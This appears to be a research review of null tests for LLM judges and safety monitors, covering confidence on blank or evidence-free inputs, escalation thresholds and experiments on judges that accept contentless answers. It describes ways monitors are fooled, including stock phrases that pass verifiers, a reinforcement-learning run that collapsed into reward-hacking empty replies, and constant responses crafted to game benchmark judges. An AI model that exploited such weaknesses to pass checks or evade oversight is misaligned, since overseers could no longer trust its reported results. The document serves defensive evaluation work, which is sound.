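If a harm classifier receives apparently random characters, "no harmful request" is probably the right verdict, and high confidence in it is reasonable. But the classifier cannot determine whether the text is safe to let through, because the characters may be a coded instruction that the receiving model can read, or what remains of a damaged file. A guard model whose only labels are "safe" and "unsafe" gives the label "safe" both to text in which it recognises no harm and to text it has established is harmless.

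How the system should handle unreadable content therefore depends on the cost of a miss. If p is the probability that the content is harmful, m the cost of letting harmful content through and r the cost of a review, then review is cheaper whenever p × m is greater than r. Suppose that one in a thousand unreadable inputs contains harmful content and that a review costs $2. For a forum's spam filter, a miss might cost $50, so passing an unreadable input has an expected cost of 5 cents and the filter should pass it. For a monitor that watches an agent with access to a payment system, a miss might cost $1 million, so the expected cost is $1,000 and the monitor should send the input to a person. The probability of harm will also rise if people learn that unreadable messages get through.

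The harm done by each kind of error is often unknown. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) scores legal research systems by adding up unnecessary reviews and wrong citations, with each wrong citation counting k times as much as a review. Demir knew of no empirical estimate of k and used 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

Engineers of safety-critical systems choose in advance how a system will fail. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes safe failures, such as a train coming to a halt, from unsafe ones, such as a crash. Sending unreadable content to review is a safe failure, because it causes a delay but limits the damage. A classifier's score of 0.99 for "not harmful" on random characters can therefore be correct even if the system should not pass them. The operator can fix this by changing the system's rule for unreadable inputs,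 without changing the classifier.

### The assumption behind escalation

Confident verdicts on meaningless inputs matter most in systems that escalate a judge's low-confidence verdicts to a person or a stronger judge. Such a system can catch the first judge's errors only if that judge's confidence is lower when it is wrong. This must also be true on unfamiliar inputs, where errors are likely and nobody has measured how often they occur.

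On familiar material the assumption can hold well. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, which pooled three public benchmarks, Jev was right on 55.1% of the items where its confidence was below 0.6 and on 97.8% of those where it was 1.00. The assumption failed in the same study when three judges had to decide whether general-purpose chatbot responses contained made-up claims, with no source to check them against. The judges agreed with human labels on 53.5% to 56.0% of the responses, close to chance, yet their mean confidences were between 0.91 and 0.96. Jev's confidence did not distinguish its right verdicts from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.498), so escalating its least confident verdicts would have been no better than escalating at random.

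Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images on degraded versions of the images, such as ones with added cloud or motion blur. Averaged over 15 models, 9.9% of test images led to a confident error and a large change in the model's internal representation. Escalation could not recover these errors because the models were confident. But *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that on blurred and noisy images, escalation based on the model's uncertainty worked better than methods trained to decide when to escalate. Confidence may therefore be an imperfect signal but still better than the alternatives. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes the reliability of this kind of escalation on unfamiliar data as largely unexplored.

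A meaningless input directly tests the assumption that confidence falls where the judge is wrong. Testing this on ordinary inputs requires correct labels, but when a contract lacks the relevant clause, we know in advance that nothing in the text supports a verdict. If confidence stays at 0.97 and the base rates do not justify it, a system with a threshold of 0.9 will accept the verdict without human review. Low confidence on a meaningless input is weaker evidence that the monitor is reliable, because confidence might fall on gibberish, which differs from real material in every respect, and stay high on a record with one crucial line missing.

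Some systems do not rely on the assumption, because they treat low-confidence verdicts like any others. Tang and Zheng list eleven early studies in which a typed decision model replaced one step of a larger process, and ten of them do not report how they handled low-confidence verdicts. If such a system ignores confidence, a null test can still reveal wrong labels, but an inflated confidence score does no harm until someone uses it.

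### How much a failure should change one's mind

A failed test is evidence about a monitor, and its strength depends on how often good monitors fail too. Take an example with invented figures. An operator thinks a new monitor is as likely to be fit for its job as not. Among unfit monitors, 60% fail the null test by returning an unjustified confident verdict. Among fit monitors, 20% do. Bayes' rule then gives

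P(unfit | fail) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

P(unfit | pass) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33

A failure raises the probability that the monitor is unfit from 50% to 75%, while a pass lowers it only to 33%. A pass is weak evidence that a monitor is fit because 40% of unfit monitors also pass.

Failing the test triples the odds that the monitor is unfit, and passing halves them, whatever the operator believed beforehand. If other tests had already brought the probability that it is unfit down to 10%, a failure would raise it to 25%, which is a reason to investigate the monitor but hardly to discard it.

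The test's usefulness depends on correct scoring. Suppose the tester counts every confident verdict as a failure, including the correct verdict that a blank exam answer is incorrect. The tester will then wrongly fail more of the fit monitors. If this raised the failure rate among fit monitors from 20% to 50%, while the rate among unfit monitors stayed at 60%, a failure would raise the probability that a monitor is unfit only from 50% to 55%, which would make the test nearly useless.

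Repeating the test helps only if a judge can fail each repetition for a different reason. Two independent failures would multiply the odds by nine and bring the probability to 90%. But a judge with a strong default answer will probably fail on both blanks and random characters, so the second failure adds little evidence. A contract without its key clause is a better second test, because a judge may handle blanks well and still fail there. Replacing the invented rates with real ones would require running the same null test on many monitors whose fitness is known from other evidence.

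### Do such inputs matter in practice?

One objection is that a monitor may never receive a meaningless input. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) accounts for this when calculating the expected loss from using a judge. It weights each type of error by its frequency and the harm it causes, so errors on blank inputs can have a weight of zero if the system rejects those inputs beforehand. This is the right way to calculate the direct damage from such errors.

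The calculation leaves out what a failure may reveal about other inputs. A default preference for "safe", for example, also affects real messages with weak signs of harm, and removing every blank would not correct those verdicts. The objection is much stronger when the cause affects only blanks, such as when the software around the judge replaces an empty field with other text. Meaningless inputs may also become more common once people use them to evade the monitor.

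Another objection is that a simple pre-check could remove meaningless inputs. It could remove blanks and repeated characters, and operators should install one for that purpose. Sending empty inputs to review takes only a few lines of code, which are easier to verify than a neural network. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's general approach of guarding AI components with simpler systems, some of them conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly.

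A pre-check of this kind cannot detect a well-written document that lacks the evidence. Demir built such a case from excerpts of American court opinions. Each excerpt cites an earlier case, and the model must choose what that case decided from five listed holdings or answer that none of them fits. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so these items cannot be identified by their format. The models still chose a holding in 30.1% (Jev) to 85.6% (GPT-4o-mini) of them. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding in 60% of the items without a correct one, and its mean stated confidence in those choices was 0.91. To catch these cases, a pre-check would have to understand the excerpt and the holdings, as the judge is already supposed to do.

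### Can a sound judge fail, or a useless one pass?

A failure on blanks does not prove that a judge is defective, because the judge may still be sound on ordinary text. Usami and colleagues found a small model that always preferred one of two blank answers but never preferred one of two identical ordinary answers. The 20% of fit monitors that fail in the Bayesian example represent cases like this. It is still reasonable to ask the operator for evidence that the failure is limited to blanks, which tests with other kinds of meaningless input can provide.

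The opposite problem is a judge that always abstains, which would pass every test where abstention is the right response. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that always returns the same verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The paper defines invariance, S, as how often the verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, and sensitivity, R, as how often the verdict changes after an edit that should change it. The stuck judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but both average 0.5, so the paper reports S and R separately. With thresholds set to keep invariance at or above 0.90, seven LLM judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and only 0.319 for sensitivity. They missed about two thirds of the edits that changed whether a scientific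 claim went beyond its evidence.

A null test likewise needs a companion test on inputs that contain a clear signal. Jev made the fewest wrong choices in Demir's experiment, but it also answered "none" on 26.2% of the items where the correct holding was on the list. Every text-generating model did so on fewer than 8%. Some of Jev's advantage on the items without a correct holding may come from answering "none" more often. That does not explain all of the advantage, because the probability that Demir's four decision models gave to "none" separated items with a correct holding from items without one fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.89.

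Accuracy figures can hide the same problem if they leave out items without a verdict. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested judges on records of what AI agents had done. On one set of 500 records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned a valid verdict for only 151. It was right on 98.7% of those, but on only 29.8% of the full set. The missing verdicts were not deliberate abstentions, but the effect is the same for an operator who needs all 500 records judged.

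### Necessary and sufficient tests

Passing a null test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a monitor to be fit. It would be necessary if fit monitors never failed, so that a failure proved a monitor unfit, but in the Bayesian example they fail 20% of the time. It would be sufficient if unfit monitors always failed, so that a pass proved a monitor fit, but in the example they fail only 60% of the time. The model that failed only on blanks shows that a judge can fail and still be sound on ordinary text, and the judge that always abstains shows that a useless judge can pass.

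A null test does become necessary if an operator makes the narrower argument that a monitor is safe to use because its confidence will fall below the threshold on every input it cannot judge. One confident verdict on such an input refutes that argument, unless a base rate justifies the confidence. The operator may still keep the monitor, but will need some other protection for those inputs, such as a pre-check or human review of a random sample of the monitor's confident verdicts.

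No realistic number of passes would make the test sufficient. If a monitor passes on 300 independently drawn strings of random characters, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such strings. Bloomfield and Rushby mention one failure in a million uses as the kind of limit a dangerous system may have to meet, and demonstrating that would take about three million passes in a row. Even then, the result would cover random strings but not contracts with a missing clause. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) tests whether a judge's accuracy falls as noise increases, and it also limits a pass to the type of noise tested. Going further would require understanding how the judge works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for current AI. They instead recommend several layers of protection, so that no single monitor has to be that reliable.

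## Experiments with blank, constant and nonsensical answers

Grading is a good way to test judges on meaningless inputs, because a blank reply to an exam question is wrong regardless of the base rate of correct answers. Most of these experiments record verdicts or scores rather than probabilities, so they show how often judges accept meaningless answers but not how confident the judges were.

### Judges that agree with people can still pass empty replies

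Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had eleven language models mark answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, with reference answers for comparison. People who marked a sample of the answers agreed almost perfectly, so the task had little ambiguity. The researchers then replaced the model answering the questions with a dummy. In one test the dummy gave a reference answer word for word, which is always correct. In the other three tests its answers were always wrong. It replied to every question with the same word of assent in two of them and repeated the question in the third.

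The judges did well with answers that repeated the question but less well with answers that only expressed agreement. Llama-2 70B marked a significant number of dummy answers correct, although it agreed fairly well with human graders on real ones. Some judges also rejected answers that matched the reference word for word, so leniency cannot explain every error.

"Agreed fairly well" needs a closer look, because two graders who both mark most answers correct will often agree by chance. Thakur and colleagues therefore used Scott's π, which corrects for this:

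π = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each mark 80% of answers correct. They will agree on 68% of answers by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), so an observed agreement of 90% gives π = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69. Llama-2 70B also scored 0.69, while the best judges reached 0.88 and people reached 0.96. A judge with a high π could still fail on dummy answers, because a sample of real answers contains very few of them.

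The researchers also estimated how often a judge marks an answer correct by default. In their model, a judge reaches the right verdict by itself with probability P_c, and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P₊. For Llama-2 70B, P_c was 0.66 and P₊ was 0.99, which implies that it accepts about 34% of wrong answers (0.34 × 0.99). For GPT-4 Turbo, the values were 0.87 and 0.69, which implies about 9%. P₊ was above 0.5 for most judges, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, which its developers had trained for judging.

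Errors on real answers followed a similar pattern. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B caught 98.3% and 96.6% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. They caught only 20% and 40% of the wrong answers in a leftover category, which includes admissions of not knowing. That category held about 1% of the answers, so the last two percentages are based on very few cases. Still, judges may be better at rejecting a definite wrong answer than a reply that contains no answer.

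### Ten answers without content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a much larger test. The judge received a question, the correct answer and a response, and had to say whether the response's final answer matched the correct one. The general-purpose models had instructions to answer "no" if the response was unclear or incomplete. The judge only had to notice that the response contained no answer, which required no knowledge of mathematics.

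The test used ten contentless responses. One was a blank space, three were punctuation marks, and six were stock phrases that introduce a worked solution, three of them in languages other than English. The researchers paired each response with 18,252 questions from five benchmarks. Multi-subject RLVR has factual and commonsense questions, and NaturalReasoning has open-ended ones. The other three, GSM8K, MATH and AIME, range from primary-school arithmetic to olympiad problems. Every "yes" was a false acceptance. The table gives the average false acceptance rate across the ten responses, as a percentage, and the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

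| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 89.1 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 62.3 | 87.6 | 78.7 | 54.0 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 20.2 | 21.5 | 17.5 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.2 | 12.8 | 22.1 | 3.9 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
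| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 6.1 | 9.4 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

A judge's result on one benchmark is a poor guide to its result on another. On Multi-subject RLVR, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both accepted fewer than 1% of the contentless responses. On AIME, Claude 4 accepted 28.2% and o1 0.4%, while on GSM8K o1 did worse than Claude 4. Claude 4 accepted the blank space alone as an answer to none of the Multi-subject questions but to 57.7% of the MATH questions. This is another reason to test a judge on the questions it will be used to grade.

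The choice of meaningless input also matters, more for some judges than for others. On Multi-subject RLVR, LLaMA3-70B accepted nine of the ten responses more than half the time, as one would expect from a judge with a strong default answer. GPT-4o was much more selective. On GSM8K, it accepted one English stock phrase 53.6% of the time and a comma 0.3% of the time. This looks more like a shortcut, since such phrases often come before correct solutions, but that shortcut does not explain why GPT-4o also accepted the blank space 35.9% of the time.

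A narrow test of General-Verifier, a model trained to check answers, could be misleading. On AIME, the model accepted one stock phrase 87.0% of the time and the blank space 50.5% of the time, but it accepted none of the other eight responses more than 5.7% of the time, so a test using only punctuation would have found almost nothing wrong.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem either. On VerifyBench, a human-labelled benchmark of answer checking, LLaMA3-70B was right on 92.5% of items and Qwen2.5-72B on 94.3%, slightly more than GPT-4o. These scores give no reason to prefer either Qwen2.5-72B or GPT-4o, although Qwen2.5-72B accepted contentless responses more than four times as often as GPT-4o.

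Zhao and colleagues recorded each judge's most probable verdict but not its probability, so a "yes" could have had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. A confidence threshold would send most of these cases to review if most of the probabilities were close to 0.51, but almost none if most were close to 0.99. The acceptance rates don't fill this gap, because a rate of 80% means that the judge said yes on 80% of the questions, not that its confidence was 0.80. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges falsely accept answers, but it provides no direct evidence about their confidence. Its newest judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, dates from May 2025, so the rates are not estimates for current models.

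### What the judge may be comparing

It is odd that a judge would accept a comma when it has been given the correct answer. Thakur and colleagues suggest that when a reply is unrelated to the question, the judge may evaluate a reference answer instead, which is correct. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared its own solution with the correct answer, and they suspect that large models in general tend to do this. In both accounts, the judge finds a match and outputs "yes" without using the response.

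If this is right, a judge that cannot see the question should make fewer such errors, because it has nothing to solve. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K, from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, from 54.0% to 0.0% on AIME and from 51.4% to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR. This fits the finding in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that a question can prompt an LLM judge to rely on its own beliefs. On NaturalReasoning, however, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so something else must be causing most of the errors there.

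Model size may have an effect, but the evidence is less clear. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) accepted the fewest contentless responses, but its agreement with people was barely better than chance. The acceptance rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 to 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues propose that the largest models are capable enough to solve the questions themselves. The two LLaMA3 models differed little, with means of 76.9% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 80.6% for the 70-billion one.

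This explanation limits how far the results apply to safety monitors. A monitor reading an agent's log usually has no correct answer to compare it with, so it cannot make this mistake. It may still mistake some other part of its prompt, such as an example in the policy, for the thing it should judge. The remedy of leaving out the question also doesn't apply well, because a monitor without its question would have nothing to decide. Zhao and colleagues recommend it only for mathematics, since judges often need the question to compare open-ended answers.

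### When something searches for an answer that passes

Zhao and colleagues came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers, and the reward was 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". During the run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Afterwards the researchers gave the model 5,000 other questions, and it replied to 94% of them with the same empty opening phrase. Nearly all the other replies were similar phrases. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct, so the model would have looked very successful to anyone who watched only the reward.

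Those replies arose during ordinary training because they were easier to produce than solutions and earned the same reward. Nobody designed them to fool the judge. This weakens the objection that a judge may never receive meaningless inputs in practice, since another system that learns from the judge's verdicts may begin to produce whatever meaningless inputs the judge accepts. The paper describes one collapsed run, which is not enough to establish how common such collapses are.

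Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", which return the same response to every instruction, to three benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Constant responses that simply asked for a high rating or praised their own quality won less than 1% of the comparisons. The researchers also designed a constant response to score highly, without access to the benchmarks' instructions. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified results were 82.6 and 8.96.

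LLM judges have a known bias towards long responses, which a length-controlled win rate adjusts for. The designed response answered nothing, but it was short, so the adjustment raised its win rate by almost ten points from 76.9%.

The designed response is an adversarial input that is meaningless only as an answer to the instructions, so the 86.5% measures how badly a determined person can mislead the judge. The figure of less than 1% is more informative about ordinary constant replies, and it is reassuring about GPT-4 as a judge of them. That figure may be low because seeing a real answer next to the empty one makes the difference obvious, whereas Zhao and colleagues' judges saw only one response at a time.

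A list of forbidden phrases would be a weak defence. Zhao and colleagues tried six close variants of their English stock phrases on GPT-4o. The model accepted these at average rates ranging from 5.4% on AIME to 26.3% on GSM8K, in the same range as for the original ten phrases.

### Voting, reasoning and retraining

A common way to make an LLM judge more reliable is to ask for its verdict several times and take the majority. This helps with occasional errors but makes habitual ones worse. If a judge accepts a contentless response with probability p each time, independently, then the majority of five verdicts accepts it with probability

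10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For p = 0.3 this is 0.16, and for p = 0.9 it is 0.99.

Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before each of five verdicts and took the majority, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-72B's mean false acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. On GSM8K alone, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. LLaMA3-8B's rate on AIME fell from 82.0% to about 8%, while LLaMA3-70B's rate on GSM8K rose from 83.4% to 96.7%. The researchers changed the prompt and the number of verdicts together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

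The results with reasoning and voting give some support to the idea that judges solve the questions themselves. All four models accepted contentless responses most often on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, less often on MATH, and least often on AIME, the hardest. For Qwen2.5-7B the rates were 87.6%, 51.6% and 4.2%. A judge that solves the question and then compares its own solution with the correct answer will find a match more often when the question is easy. Step-by-step reasoning would make the judge more likely to work through the problem in this way.

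Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 responses with verdicts. They had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these truncated answers "no". They checked that none of the truncated answers matched the ten test responses. After training on all 180,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B accepted an average of 0.1% of the contentless responses, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any one benchmark.

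Most of the drop came from the ordinary examples rather than the truncated answers. Qwen2.5-7B had a mean rate of 12.6% without any of this training. A version that other researchers had trained on only the original 160,000 examples averaged 1.1%, with a maximum of 11.5%. Adding the truncated answers lowered the mean to 0.1%. The verdicts in the original set came from Qwen2.5-72B, which itself accepted two thirds of the contentless responses. A smaller model can apparently learn from another judge's verdicts on ordinary answers without picking up its tendency to accept empty ones.

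The extra examples did not make the judge reject everything. Its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa (which also corrects for chance), was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the version without truncated answers. Its accuracy was 94.5% on VerifyBench, compared with 95.0% for the other version, and 84.4% on a harder set of items, compared with 82.5%.

The retrained judge also improved on inputs unlike the truncated answers used to train it. Those answers were all first sentences of solutions, yet on NaturalReasoning the acceptance rate for a blank space fell from 11.5% to 0.1%. How far this improvement extends is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues suggest further work on phrases that typically come at the end of a solution, such as those announcing a final check, and they tried their variant phrases only on GPT-4o. A judge that passes after retraining should also be tested with a new search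 for inputs that fool it, as Hein and colleagues' image classifier was.

### Two identical answers should tie

Giving a judge two identical answers to compare is a null test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If the judge may declare a tie, it should always do so. Usami and colleagues call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in the dark. They count blank answers separately from ordinary text.

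Their first experiment gave three small or medium-sized models 40 pairs of empty answers, 40 pairs containing only spaces or similar characters, and 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers. Llama-3.1-8B, the small model that failed only on blanks, preferred one answer in all 80 blank or whitespace pairs and in none of the 40 ordinary ones. Pooling these results gives a dark current of 67%, which doesn't describe the model's behavior on either kind of input. The 80 failures are also weaker evidence than 80 independent tests would be, because the researchers used a single prompt for each kind of blank pair and sent it 40 times to a model set to give its most probable output.

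Llama's problem may not have been limited to blanks, despite its 40 ties on identical ordinary answers. Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that met the same requirements in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Llama never declared a tie, and in 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same position both times, regardless of which answer was there. A strong preference for one position may also explain its verdicts on blanks. If so, the test with blanks revealed a fault that also affects ordinary text but didn't show up when the ordinary answers were identical. Llama still chose the better answer in 61% of cases when the answers differed by one requirement, and in all cases when they differed by five.

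Usami and colleagues set two working gates to decide whether a judge is fit for use. A judge passes the null gate if one can be 95% confident that it picks a winner between identical answers less than 5% of the time. It passes the usefulness gate if one can be 95% confident that it chooses the better of two different answers at least 75% of the time. Ties and invalid outputs count as failures at this gate. The researchers chose both limits in advance but did not derive them from the needs of any application.

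The null gate sets a minimum size for the test. If a judge declares a tie on all n identical pairs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This limit is below 5% only when n is at least 59, and it is 2.9% when n = 102. The calculation treats the pairs as independent random draws, which is an approximation.

The main study used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels some responses as better than others. For each item, the judge compared the better response with an identical copy and, separately, with a worse response of similar length. One version of the instructions was neutral, and a strict version told the judge to declare a tie unless one response had a material advantage. Usami and colleagues later repeated the test with two other judges, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b.

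| Judge | Instructions | Winner picked between identical answers | Upper limit | Better answer chosen | Lower limit | Passes both gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 82.4% | 77.9% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 58.8% | 53.9% | No |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 87.3% | 83.3% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 79.4% | 74.5% | No |
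| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 90.7% | 86.8% | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 89.7% | 85.8% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 6.0% | 89.2% | 85.3% | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 2.9% | 86.8% | 82.4% | Yes |

With strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B judged every pair of identical answers correctly but chose the better of two different answers only 58.8% of the time. The instructions made it abstain more often. Over 204 comparisons, its ties rose from 1 to 67 and its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16.

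Whether that makes it a worse judge depends on how bad a tie is compared with a wrong choice. If every tie goes to a person for review, the strict instructions avoid 19 wrong choices but add 66 reviews, which is worthwhile if a wrong choice is more than about three and a half times as bad as a review. The usefulness gate treats a tie and a wrong choice as equally bad, so a cautious monitor may need a different gate.

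In the neutral gpt-oss-120b result, the judge picked a winner in 2 of 102 pairs, a rate of 2%. With so few pairs, the upper limit on that rate is 6.0%, so the test narrowly failed to establish that the rate is below 5%. It did not show that the rate is above 5% either.

The same study includes a harder test than comparing identical text. Usami and colleagues wrote pairs of short programs that looked different but gave the same output for every input in a stated range, which they checked exhaustively. Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super judged all 96 pairs to be ties in both orders, and all three cleared the usefulness gate when one of the programs was faulty. The programs came from eight simple templates, so a judge could do well here and still struggle with real code. All of these later tests used ordinary text or code as duplicates, so they did not test how the newer judges handle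 blanks.

A model can pass both gates on average and still have a serious weakness. On a larger set of 485 items, Qwen3.5-35B never picked a winner between identical answers, and under strict instructions it chose the better response in 79.7% of comparisons. That figure fell to 37.7% on the items that tested precise instruction-following. A monitor that checks whether an agent has followed a detailed policy does a fairly similar job, so its operator would need a separate result for that kind of item.

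### Nonsense that sounds impressive

Some meaningless text is elaborate enough to sound like good writing. The News' *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026) describes a test in which Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate short texts out of ten for literary quality. He started with a plain text about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera, then made it more and more far-fetched by adding ornate and technical vocabulary. The most extreme versions were almost complete nonsense. The models consistently rated nonsense more highly, even when they reasoned before answering.

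The article reports no ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. Literary quality has no answer key, so a high mark for an obscure sentence is harder to call an error than a "yes" for a blank exam answer. Henry Shevlin, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the work, doubts that people are very different from the models. Comparing the models' ratings with human ratings of the same texts would help settle this.

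Heilig's other result is more relevant to monitors. When he added nonsense to an argument, it sometimes raised the models' assessment of the argument and sometimes lowered it. A lower assessment is defensible, since the nonsense makes the text worse, but nothing justifies a higher one. If monitors behave the same way, meaningless text could change the verdict on a record that also contains real evidence, and a pre-check for blank or unreadable inputs would not prevent this. Shevlin gives the example of academic journals that use language models to review submissions, where such an effect would be easy to exploit.

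Once a null test is published, developers can modify a model to recognise it. Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI did this after he described a similar experiment in August 2025. The News reports that GPT models later began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". If he is right, a good result on those phrases would no longer show how the model rates other nonsense, and a tester would have to write new ones.

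## Experiments that remove or corrupt the evidence

A monitor may receive an ordinary-looking document in which the decisive passage is missing or wrong, which is harder to recognise than a blank answer. Researchers have built such inputs by cutting evidence out of documents, removing the correct answer from a list, adding an outdated summary to a log, and gradually corrupting the input. In most of these experiments, they record the judge's probabilities as well as its verdicts, which shows directly how certain a judge can be without good evidence.

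### Documents without the decisive passage

*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* tests Laya, whose English version accepts at most 512 tokens. The question and its options come first, and in this study they left room for 444 to 485 tokens of text. The software cuts any excess from the end of the text and sets a flag, but the probabilities look like those for a complete document.

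The researchers placed each of 177 short labelled texts inside a longer document of filler, mostly office notices about things like room bookings and badge rules. The questions were of five kinds, with between 2 and 12 options. By moving the labelled text and changing the size of the window, the researchers put the evidence inside or outside the part that the model read. They tested the released model and two versions with extra training, one on short texts only and one on long documents as well. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn request without the evidence gets lower confidence than one with it.

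| Version of Laya | Accuracy without the evidence | Accuracy with it | Mean confidence without the evidence | Mean confidence with it | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 26.4% | 38.5% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Extra training on short texts | 27.2% | 40.8% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Extra training that included long documents | 27.2% | 68.4% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The released model's equal confidence with and without the evidence has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that it made little use of the evidence even when the whole document was in its window. In that setting, its accuracy was 60.5% when the evidence came first and 38.4% when just 100 tokens of notices preceded it. Removing evidence that a model mostly does not use would not be expected to lower its confidence. This does not explain the result for the version trained on long documents, which did use the evidence.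 Without the evidence, that version's accuracy dropped by 41 points, while its mean confidence dropped by only 0.05.

That version's AUROC of 0.55 is also an average over questions with opposite results. On the hardware question the AUROC was 0.77, so low confidence was a useful warning that the evidence was missing. On the sentiment question it was 0.24, meaning the model was usually more confident without the evidence than with it.

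### How a moderate confidence can hide a default

When documents contained 800 tokens of notices and no evidence, the released model still gave the same answer to each question most of the time. Its mean confidence on these documents was 0.57, which suggests it was unsure, but it gave one answer to the three-way sentiment question about 91% of the time. On the hardware question, which had five options, it gave the same answer 98.1% of the time. The lowest figure for any question was 71.3%.

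These numbers are compatible because confidence depends on how probability is spread over the options in a single verdict, while a default shows up only across many verdicts. Suppose a judge returns the probabilities 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18 for every document without evidence. Each verdict has an entropy of 1.41 bits out of a possible 1.58. Delaunay found that some models report one minus normalised entropy as their confidence, which here would be only 0.11. But software that acts on the most probable option would choose the same one every time. A null test should therefore count how often each verdict occurs as well as record the confidence.

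Confidence also varied between requests, which the mean does not show. When the evidence lay outside the window, the released model had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 17.3% of requests and at least 0.99 on 9.6%. About seven in ten of these very confident verdicts were wrong. The mean of 0.57 was also high for these questions, since an even split would have given 0.27.

An escalation system with a threshold of 0.9 would accept 69.0% of verdicts from the version trained on long documents when that version had read the evidence, and 18.2% of those would be wrong. Without the evidence, the system would still accept 59.3%, and 65.2% of those would be wrong. An operator who had tested the threshold only on complete documents would expect the lower error rate but could get the higher one on documents that exceed the window.

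Some of the default answers may be defensible. A page of office notices is neutral in tone, so a model that judges the document as a whole might reasonably call it neutral. The researchers suggest that Laya judges documents this way, but they did not test the idea. It fits poorly with their finding that the three versions defaulted to different answers. If the notices clearly supported one answer, the versions should have agreed on it more often.

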